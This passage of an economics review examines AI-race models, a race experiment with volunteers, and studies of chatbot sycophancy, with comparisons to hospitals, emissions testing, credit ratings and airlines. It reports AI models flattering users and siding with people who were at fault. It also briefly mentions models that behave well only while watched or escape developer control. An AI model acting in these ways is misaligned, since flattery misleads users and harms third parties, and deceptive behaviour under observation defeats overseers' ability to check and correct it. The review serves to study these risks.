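*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more companies share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

They also find that a company can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but companies race anyway "because other firms are racing," as Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that a rival caused.

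For example, suppose success is worth 10 to the winner, a disaster means a loss of 50 for every company, and the chance of disaster is 20%. Reaching AGI is then worth 8 minus 10, or −2, to the winner on average. If five equally matched companies race, each has a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 8 on average, so taking part is worth 1.6 to each. A company would gain by dropping out only if its absence lowered the chance of disaster by more than 3.2 percentage points. Otherwise each company does better by staying in, even though all five could be better off if nobody raced.

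This may explain why some executives ask for AI to be regulated while investing billions in it. Bueno de Mesquita says in the same article that companies may support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

The critical number also determines whether giving each company more resources is dangerous. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few companies, the resources may also make AGI safer, because developers can put more into both speed and safety, but above the critical number they make it more dangerous. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the turning point depends instead on how quickly safety becomes harder as systems improve. A government deciding whether to restrict computing power would need to know both this rate and the critical number, and the rate is especially hard to measure.

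### How far two companies would go

Companies in the models above choose their level of caution only once. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies decide at every moment whether to keep developing their technology or stop for good. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, and the risk of one at any moment never falls as the more advanced company's technology improves. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning money from what they have built.

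A company therefore compares the hazard rate with the rate at which further development would raise its profits. If another month would raise its profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, it continues. If the risk is 4%, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

Fudenberg and Koh use this comparison to find two limits on how far the technology goes. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop. The upper limit is where a company would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop advancing. Before that point, each company expects to profit from pulling slightly ahead, but both keep advancing, so neither gains a lead.

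The two limits can be far apart. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, sales shift towards whichever company has the better technology. With one set of illustrative values, the monopolist would stop at the lower limit, after 1.9 units of time, when the chance that a disaster has already happened is 44%. The upper limit is 3.5 units, by which time the chance is 78%. In the equilibrium they calculate for a contest of this intensity, both companies continue to the upper limit. The numbers are not forecasts, but they show how much danger even a monopolist may accept when a disaster costs it only its own profits.

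The companies at least stop at the upper limit, because each can see what the other does. Beyond that point, a company would want to stop if its rival had stopped. Each therefore knows that if it stops, the other will follow, so neither goes further.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe hurts all the competitors whoever causes it, so the loss cancels out when a company decides whether to deploy before its rival. Making the catastrophe worse therefore does not slow the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a higher hazard rate makes both limits come sooner, because a company that stops can persuade its rival to stop too.

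### Slow detection and low trust

This cooperation may fail if a company takes a long time to learn that its rival has stopped. The company that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps racing, and the danger remains. If the expected delay is long enough, neither company gains by stopping first. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh work out how long is too long for a simple case with a constant hazard rate. The critical average delay is

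(λ − α + β) / (r × α)

Here λ is the hazard rate, r is the rate at which companies discount future profits, α is the rate at which a company's progress raises its own profits, and β is the rate at which that progress lowers its rival's profits. With illustrative values of 1 for λ, 0.1 for r, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, the critical delay is 15 units of time. If a unit is a year, the companies could take more than a decade on average to notice each other's decisions without making an endless race self-sustaining.

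That is reassuring, but the illustration uses a very high hazard rate. At a rate of 1 a year, the companies would have only a 37% chance of surviving each year of the race, so they have a strong reason to end it. Even with a longer delay, other equilibria remain in which both companies stop. With a very short delay, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each company would still like the other to stop first, so both may wait for a while and push the technology past the upper limit.

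Low trust can do more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each company suspects its rival will never stop, whatever happens. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even when both companies are in fact willing to stop.

With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, disaster is certain if each company thinks its rival is less than about 9% likely to be willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, the companies may either stop together at once or race forever. Above 17%, a company does better by stopping first if its rival seems likely enough to keep going. At 50%, the chance that two willing companies race forever is at most about 4%.

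As before, these thresholds are low because racing forever is worth very little when disaster is so likely. A company that put the yearly risk at 1% would expect to gain much more from continuing. Disagreement about the risk could therefore matter as much as distrust, but this model leaves it out because both companies know the true rate.

Detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help. Suppose each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If detection takes three years on average, they might stop together on an agreed date. If it takes one year, each would rather continue until it saw that the other had stopped, so the agreement would collapse. If it takes six months, the rival would notice soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile. A moderately good monitoring system could therefore be worse than a poor one, but only when the companies'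 trust in each other falls within a narrow range.

The model may overstate the prospects for cooperation, partly because it assumes that a company can't restart after stopping. If companies could restart, they might continue past the upper limit because they expected their rivals to resume, though the threat of resuming might also persuade them to stop earlier. Fudenberg and Koh leave this case to later work, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies companies that can change speed at any time.

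The other assumption is that stopping removes the danger. If existing systems remained dangerous, a company would gain less by stopping. Even a severe risk would not end the race if it were constant, because the company would face it whether or not it stopped. Higher background risk could even prolong the race, since a company that already expects a disaster has less to lose by causing one.

### Why the two kinds of model disagree

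Tsoy's travel agencies spend money on safety because it lowers their costs and brings them customers. An agency that finishes its safety training a month later than its rival suffers no permanent loss. The race models assume that being first or ahead brings a large reward and that safety work slows a company down. These two assumptions account for most of the disagreement.

The first assumption is open to question. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants to a market can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some studies find this advantage often outweighs that of being first. AI development may also have no finish line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead. Askell and colleagues say their own analysis covers more pessimistic cases. Trout, however, suggests we should assume that leading developers believe whoever wins the race to AGI will decide the fate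 of humanity. Developers who believe this have a reason to race even if they are wrong.

Whether the second assumption holds depends on the kind of safety. A coding agent that deletes its users' files is a worse product, so fixing it may help a company win. A company that spends six months checking whether the agent would deceive its overseers may learn something vital that no customer will pay for. Trout similarly expects fierce competition to produce considerable investment in preventing many ordinary accidents, but finds that developers neglect catastrophic risks. The evidence includes reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

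Both kinds of model can therefore describe the same company, which may put more work into preventing the failures its customers see and less into preventing the rest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to estimate how much less.

### Fewer rivals and more market power

If rivalry causes the danger, governments might reduce the number of rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. When every team knows the others' capabilities and enmity is 1, going from five teams to two reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. The winner's safety depends only on its lead over the second-place team, so merging the fourth and fifth teams would change nothing, while merging the first two would allow the winner to be more careful.

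But companies with fewer rivals can charge more and have less reason to fix faults that make customers leave. In Tsoy's model, a cartel chooses less safety than competing firms do. Askell and colleagues likewise expect that a company able to keep out all future competitors would have weaker market incentives to be careful, though it would still have some. A merger could therefore lower catastrophic risk but make everyday products worse. Trout also cites a warning that a company with a decisive lead could turn its economic dominance into political control.

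Monopoly would not remove the catastrophic risk either. The monopolist in Fudenberg and Koh's example runs a 44% risk of disaster because it ignores the harm to everyone else. Decker argues that a company with a lead and market power can afford costly precautions. The race models mostly support this, but such a company may still take too few precautions.

Governments could instead subsidise one company's computing to help it pull ahead. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because the other companies can hardly compete and the favoured one can focus on safety. This is close to creating a monopoly, and it works only if the company wants to win rather than to build the most capable system possible. A smaller subsidy often lowers overall safety if the company receiving it is only somewhat more worried about safety than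 its rivals, since they may cut corners to keep up.

Companies could also cooperate on safety alone. Askell and colleagues point out that an agreement to maintain some level of safety work would leave companies free to compete on research. Governments would have to watch what else the companies agreed on. A price war is also a collective action problem for companies, but it benefits their customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end one.

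Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see merit in consolidation, but also in a cautious public project, even though it would add a competitor. Private developers would feel less pressure to hurry if they knew that the government's project put safety before speed, but they would have to believe that it would stay cautious even if it fell behind.

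## Experiments on rivals in a race and on what users choose

The race models assume that each company works out its best reply to the others. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race by having volunteers play one for small sums of money (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*). They found signs that one player's unsafe choices encourage the other's, but their design could not show whether competition itself makes people less careful. Other experiments have tested what users want from a chatbot, which matters because the market argument depends on customers recognising a better-aligned system and preferring it.

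### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people on Prolific, a website where researchers hire study participants, and matched them in pairs. The two people in each pair played companies competing for "technological supremacy". The main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. Two safe players earned 1 point each, two unsafe players earned 2 each, and when their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

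The winner then risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of their moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who tied faced the same kind of risk, and losers faced none.

These rules made a single unsafe move very tempting. In a race of nine rounds, the average length that the rules imply, a player could expect to earn this many points:

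| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| The player makes one unsafe move, the rival none | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| The rival makes one unsafe move, the player none | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Both always play unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A player could win the prize by making just one more unsafe move than the rival, and doing so had little downside even when the maximum risk was 90%. But in the groups where the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, if both players kept making unsafe moves, they ended up much worse off than if both had stayed safe. Askell and colleagues describe the same collective action problem.

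### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before they collected data. They expected players to choose safe moves more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general attitude to risk to predict how they played. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose unsafe moves about 56% of the time in both groups. In an earlier task, they had picked from gambles ranging from a sure payment to a coin toss between almost nothing and a large sum, and these picks did not predict their choices in the race.

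A possible reason for the first result, based on the table, is that the first one or two unsafe moves paid off at either level of risk. But players made well over two. In the 90% group, a pair who both played unsafe 56% of the time could expect to earn little more than half of what they would have earned by both staying safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han later added the 10% group, whose members played unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between this group and the 60% group looks like the effect of risk that the researchers originally expected (one caption in the paper has it backwards), but the groups played in different months and had different mixes of nationalities. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics and allow for partners' influence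 on each other.

After the registered hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Such exploratory analysis can suggest ideas to test, but it is more likely to pick up patterns that are due to chance. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so, with a coefficient of 0.607. That makes the odds about 1.8 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to 65%.

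The estimate is smaller in the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own general tendency to play unsafe. There, the odds rise by only about a third, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the larger estimate may therefore come from differences between pairs rather than from players reacting to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these associations do not prove that one move caused the next, since every choice depended on the whole history of the race.

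The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had been safe, being a full step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the regression leaves out the player's first move. Among players whose last move was unsafe and whose rival's was safe, the estimated effect is reversed, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

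Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model to explain the results, in which players imitate whichever strategies earn the most. Some players always play safe, some always play unsafe, and the rest start either safe or unsafe and then copy their rival's last move. When imitation closely follows earnings, always playing unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%. Starting unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting safe and then copying does best at 90%. The model roughly reproduces how often people played unsafe in each group. But Fernández Domingos and Han chose the strategies after seeing the data and adjusted the model to fit, so the match is not an independent test.

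### Two limits of the race experiment

Every participant had a rival and a prize for beating that rival. Only the maximum risk varied between groups, so the experiment can't show whether people would have played more safely without competition. To find out, researchers would have to compare these players with people who made the same choices alone, or who had rivals but no prize for finishing first. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they held competition constant. They still conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, which may be good advice but goes beyond what their data show.

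They do cite earlier experiments that come closer to the question. In contests for prizes, people often took greater risks when doing so improved their standing relative to others, when they had little chance of winning, or when more of the reward went to the winner. The results varied with the contest's details, and most of these studies did not involve repeated decisions about developing a technology.

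The second limit is that players risked only their own money, and at most a few pounds of it. A careless winner lost their own earnings, and the rival lost nothing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster is the worst outcome for every team, and the dispute over AI is largely about harm to people who are not in the race. Players might have taken more care if their choices could have hurt somebody else, or less care if somebody else had borne the whole loss.

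The finding about the rival's last move still seems worth pursuing. It fits the argument from the previous section that a company may be careful if it expects its rivals to be careful too. If AI companies react to each other in this way, a visible safety measure at one company could make the next company's decision easier, and a visible shortcut could do the opposite. But company boards deliberate for longer than volunteers on a website, and they have lawyers, customers and regulators to think about. (The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, gave Han funding for research on this subject.)

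### Whether users want more flattery

Unlike the volunteers in the race, real AI companies have customers to please. Sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter its users and agree with them too readily, is a fault that customers may enjoy, so it tests the market argument particularly well. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it was too flattering, so there is presumably some limit to what users or companies will accept.

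Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether people want a more flattering chatbot than they already have. They recruited 1,510 people in the United States and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included dividing money between a savings account and an investment fund, estimating a tax bill and choosing how much to give a stranger. Most had real money at stake. Each decision went as follows:

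1. The participant read about the decision and said which way they were leaning.
2. Chance determined whether they got no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or a more flattering one.
3. Those with a chatbot discussed the decision with it for between two and a half and four minutes.
4. The participant made the decision.
5. Those with a chatbot rated it for usefulness and enjoyment, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one in a future conversation.

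The flattering version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. This raised the share of its arguments that supported the participant's leaning from 62% to 77%. Conlon and Schwardmann also varied at random whether the chatbot ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, which gives a useful comparison:

| | Effect of more flattery | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
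|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, on a scale of 1 to 5 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, on a scale of 1 to 5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Share who wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

Participants did not want more flattery, and if anything they slightly disliked it, which mildly supports the market argument. But the share who wanted the same chatbot fell by just 1.5 points, a change that is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to a fall of about 3 points. Participants cared several times as much about having the newer model. Based on these results, a company that had to choose between reducing flattery and releasing a better model sooner would have more reason to release the model.

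The effects on people's decisions were much larger than on their ratings. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by about a fifth, apparently because the chatbot raised points people had overlooked. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the gap to widen. The more flattering chatbot hardly narrowed the gap.

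In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors. The more flattering one reduced them by less, although the difference was not always statistically significant, and it made people more certain of their answers than the ordinary one did. Its users lost most of the moderating effect of the advice but rated it only 0.07 points lower out of 5, which puts little pressure on a company to fix the fault.

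The experiment also doesn't show that people prefer candour to flattery, because the ordinary chatbot was already flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, and each model gave, on average, more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no clear trend in flattery since 2024 and suggest that companies may already have settled on roughly the amount that users like. If so, customer demand limits flattery to the amount customers like, which may not be the amount that leads to the best decisions.

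### When users prefer to hear that they are right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

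They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read an AI response that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. Half of them got a version instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other half got one instructed to treat their actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

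In both experiments, people rated the agreeable responses about 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They also trusted the agreeable model more. But the agreeable responses left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. That willingness was 28% lower in the imagined conflicts and 10% lower in the real ones.

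*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 people. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, neither a more neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the response came from an AI reduced the effect of the sycophancy.

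Much of the apparent contradiction between these results and Conlon and Schwardmann's probably comes from what each team compared. Cheng and colleagues, at least in their live experiment, compared an agreeable chatbot with one that condemned the user, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with a more flattering one. People could easily prefer agreement to condemnation without wanting extra praise. Neither comparison tests whether users would leave if today's chatbots became somewhat more candid without becoming hostile, which may be the most useful thing for a developer to know.

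The tasks also differed. People estimating a tax bill want the correct answer, and may earn a bonus for it, so empty encouragement obviously works against them. A quarrel with a friend has no answer sheet, and people describing one have their self-image at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more harm in such personal matters. Participants in their experiment were less keen to consult a chatbot about moral decisions than about other decisions, but many people do ask chatbots for personal advice.

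The two teams also measured demand differently. Cheng and colleagues asked people who had each encountered only one version of a model how likely they were to return to it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants used several chatbots and then chose whether to keep the one they had just used. That choice took effect for only a randomly selected 1% of participants, and it determined only which chatbot they would use for a few minutes. Neither team observed people buying or cancelling subscriptions.

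Cheng and colleagues' results are more worrying for the market argument because part of the harm falls on someone other than the customer. If a chatbot persuades a user that they don't owe a friend an apology, the user leaves satisfied, so a company could please its users at other people's expense without anyone complaining. The experiments measured what people said they intended to do, so they don't establish how many apologies went unmade.

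Flattery also complicates the best example of commercially useful alignment work, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Cheng and colleagues point out that if people rate flattering answers highly, training on their ratings can make a model more flattering. Developers can correct for this by giving raters better instructions or measuring sycophancy separately, but they need a reason beyond the ratings to do so.

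### What buyers would pay for safety

Ratings are a poor substitute for prices in measuring the market incentive, which depends on how much more users and businesses will pay for an AI system that fails less often, and on which failures they will pay to avoid. Good independent evidence on this is hard to find. Companies that sell AI products or related services publish surveys about trust, but they have an interest in the answers. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) uses a more careful method, asking people to choose between imaginary subscriptions with different prices and features. But Zou works for the company Profound, and the features concern privacy and advertising rather than safety.

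Another weakness of imaginary purchases is that people can claim to value something without paying for it. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, describes a way around this. Participants state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four models, and the researchers then pick one model at random. Participants who bid at least what that model costs to provide get access at that cost, while the rest get no access and pay nothing.

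Under these rules, people do best by bidding exactly what a subscription is worth to them. Suppose it is worth £3 to someone and costs £2 to provide. If they bid £3, they get it for £2. Bidding £1 wouldn't lower the price, and they would miss out. If the subscription cost £4 to provide, a bid of £5 would leave them paying £4 for something worth £3 to them.

Researchers could use the same procedure to measure how much people would pay for safety. They would offer equally capable models that failed at different rates, and tell bidders the rates. They should test each kind of failure separately, because people might pay a good deal for a model that deleted their files less often and very little for one that was less likely to help a stranger commit fraud. The first result would support the argument that markets reward safety that customers can see, and the second would confirm that this argument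 does not extend to third-party harm.

Business buyers would need a separate study. A bank that uses a chatbot to advise customers has a reputation to protect and may face lawsuits, so it could well pay more for reliability than an individual would. Anthropic's focus on safety may have helped it win business customers, but companies also choose suppliers for price, performance and compatibility with their existing software, and sales figures do not measure how much safety contributed. A bank that pays to avoid bad advice might still not pay for tests of whether the model could one day escape its developer's control.

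## Evidence from other industries

Competition seems to have made English hospitals safer and New York's vehicle emissions testers less honest. Customers' goals explain much of the difference, since patients want to survive, while the owner of a polluting car wants it to pass. Studies of credit rating agencies and airlines are harder to interpret.

| | Who suffers from poor quality | What the customer wants | What researchers found |
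|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals | Patients | Good care, which patients can partly judge | Better survival where hospitals had more rivals |
| Emissions tests | People who breathe the air | A pass | More lenient tests where stations had more rivals |
| Credit ratings | Investors | A high rating | Higher and less accurate ratings as a third agency grew, though other economists dispute the rise |
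| Airlines | Passengers and crew | A safe flight, which passengers cannot check in advance | More accidents at less profitable airlines |

### Hospitals that had to attract patients

England's National Health Service (NHS) runs public hospitals that treat patients free of charge. Until 2006, doctors generally sent people to a local hospital, so even hospitals in big cities hardly competed. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) describes how the economists Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper studied the effects of changing this. The NHS told doctors to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals, and it launched a website where patients could compare waiting times. It also began to pay hospitals according to each patient's diagnosis, and let them keep any money left over.

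Patients moved towards hospitals with shorter waits, fewer infections and better survival records for heart attacks. Gaynor and colleagues compared hospitals that had many others nearby with more isolated ones, whose patients gained little real choice. The 30-day survival rate for heart attack patients was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. The hospitals with more competition did not spend noticeably more, either in total or per patient. Gaynor and colleagues valued the lives saved in 2007 at almost $500 million, or nearly 5,000 extra years of life at $100,000 each.

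The comparison accounts for changes that affected all hospitals alike, but it could still be misleading if something else was improving care in crowded areas at the same time.

The reform mainly gave a choice of hospital to people planning their treatment. People having a heart attack rarely choose their hospital, but the hospitals that competed for planned treatment apparently became better at emergencies too. Better management may be the reason. The American Economic Association cites a later survey in which English hospitals facing more competition tended to have better management practices.

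This is the best evidence from any of these industries for the market argument's third premise, that safety work done to win customers carries over to other problems. But here the work carried over only from one group of patients to another in the same hospital. Free care also helped, because a hospital could not attract patients by offering worse care at a lower price. AI companies can compete on price, speed and capability.

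### Emissions tests that customers wanted to be lenient

New York State also fixes the price of a vehicle emissions test, so private test stations have to compete on quality. Drivers care most about whether their car passes. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed about 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at more than 11,000 stations.

Most stations are repair shops and make much more from repairs than from tests, which cost about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year. A station could therefore protect its repair business by passing a car that should have failed, and the pollution would mostly harm other people.

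Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this increase meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had roughly three times that effect.

Perhaps stations in crowded areas simply tested cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues found a similar effect after allowing for each car's model, age and mileage and for the station's neighbourhood. They also looked at where the effect was strongest:

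- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, were no more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- New stations, which had few regular customers, responded to rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones.
- Rivals made almost no difference to the results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations.
- Rivals made a clear difference for cars built in 2000 or earlier, which are easier to cheat on, and almost none for newer cars.

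Bennett and colleagues caution that they cannot prove competition caused the leniency, because stations choose where to open. But it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all four patterns. They estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no station had faced a nearby rival. That figure may understate the harm, because the dirtiest 5% of cars produce about half of all vehicle emissions.

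Competition may also lead carmakers to cheat. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected when the cars were being tested and changed how they ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how researchers compared carmakers' actual emissions with the strength of their competition, measured by each company's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers. The researchers found more cheating where competition was stronger.

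An AI company can also offer customers leniency by making a model that refuses fewer requests. A user who wants to make sexual images of a classmate would prefer such a model, just as the owner of a polluting car prefers a lenient station. But AI companies may face less pressure to be lenient, because they have many honest ways to attract customers, while New York's stations could not even offer a discount.

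### Credit ratings paid for by the company being rated

Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts. Investors use the ratings for free, while the company that issues a bond usually pays the agency to rate it. The company wants a high rating so it can borrow more cheaply. Agencies used to charge investors, but they switched in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

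Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the credit rating business. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied what happened as a third agency, Fitch, grew. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Because this growth was uneven, Becker and Milbourn could compare industries. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, Fitch's average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea and road transport.

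Where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and S&P's became worse at predicting which companies would default. In one of Becker and Milbourn's calculations, when Fitch's share was small, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer, or "investment grade". When Fitch's share was large, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

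Companies' accounts predicted defaults as well as before, so defaults had not simply become harder to predict. This suggests that the agencies were doing their job less well.

Becker and Milbourn think that competition made a good reputation less valuable. Suppose a rating agency can earn an extra 3 today by inflating its ratings, but will lose half of its future business when investors notice. If its future business is worth 10, it would lose 5, so it stays honest. If a new rival reduces the value of that business to 4, the agency would lose only 2, so it inflates the ratings. S&P told a stock analyst in June 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues", but the value of a reputation depends on the revenues it will bring later.

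Slow feedback weakens reputation further. An agency often rates a corporate bond 10 or even 20 years before the company has to repay it, and nobody can fully judge the rating until then. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, whose work improves with competition, according to other researchers. Stock analysts make short-term predictions and are paid indirectly by the investors who use those predictions. Either difference could explain why competition helped.

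Other economists doubt that competition inflated the ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also used Fitch's market share to measure competition. They found no relation between that share and ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries that might affect both. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for differences that stayed constant over time, so the disagreement is partly about which statistical method removes the differences that change. The evidence that competition lowers quality is therefore weaker for credit ratings than for emissions tests.

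The effect of competition may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. DBRS itself seems to have been relatively lenient, so a lenient newcomer evidently doesn't always make its competitors more lenient.

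The nearest equivalent in AI would be companies that test other companies' models for danger. If each developer could choose and pay its own tester, the testers would have the same reason as rating agencies to please their clients. Feedback about the rarest dangers would be even slower than it is for ratings. More competition among testers might then make the tests less demanding. A government or an industry body could avoid some of this by choosing the testers itself.

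### Airlines under financial pressure

Air passengers want safety, but they can't see how well an airline maintains its planes. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and of less serious incidents, and the link was strongest among smaller airlines.

Rose's finding is only indirect evidence about competition. If competition cuts an airline's profits, and lower profits lead it to spend less on safety, then competition makes flying more dangerous. Rose tested the link between profits and accidents, which might also reflect something like poor management that both lowers profits and causes accidents.

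A later study suggests that the relationship between profits and safety is nonlinear. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's research on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in their recent past. An airline's chance of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% by which its results differed from its profit goal, in either direction.

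On these figures, an airline is most dangerous when it is close to its profit target. A small cut in safety spending might be enough to reach the target, whereas an airline far below it would still miss and one far above it has no need to cut. If AI companies behave similarly, the risk would be greatest when a company is close to meeting a launch date or a revenue forecast that investors are watching. This is speculative, since an airline's profit target is only loosely comparable to the expectations that AI companies face.

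Even expert buyers can miss a serious fault. Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and airlines ordered thousands. Few of their pilots knew about software that could repeatedly push the plane's nose down if a single sensor gave a false reading. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Airlines employ engineers and test pilots, and they have far more to lose from a bad purchase than someone choosing a chatbot, but they did not find the fault in time.

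### What regulators and investigators contributed

In most of these industries, customers had help choosing. English patients could choose between hospitals because the government published waiting times, required doctors to offer alternatives and set the payments. Before that, patients wanted to survive just as much, but this put little pressure on their hospitals.

Customers could probably do as much for AI only if someone published failure rates that buyers could compare. A company with a good record might publish its own voluntarily, but one with a bad record would not, and buyers could not easily check any figures that a company did publish.

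New York's regulators had to work against what customers wanted. In 2010 they audited testing stations nearly 7,000 times, sometimes undercover. These audits and consumer complaints led them to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. Even so, stations facing more competition were more lenient in the years that Bennett and colleagues studied.

A small change in the test may have reduced cheating more than the audits did. Mechanics can cheat by erasing the fault codes stored in a car's computer. This also resets the computer's engine checks, which show as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allow two incomplete checks on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on later cars. When researchers at the University of California, Riverside, erased the codes on failing cars, half the cars could pass with two incomplete checks. Allowing only one cut the opportunity for fraud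 by another half.

That stricter limit is probably why competition had almost no effect on the results for newer cars. The comparison is imperfect because cars built before and after 2001 differ in other ways, but it suggests that a regulator can sometimes remove the harm from competition by making a test harder to cheat, without reducing the number of competitors. AI regulators would first need a test that is hard to cheat. For the most serious dangers, such as a model that deliberately behaves well while people are watching, nobody has a test known to be reliable.

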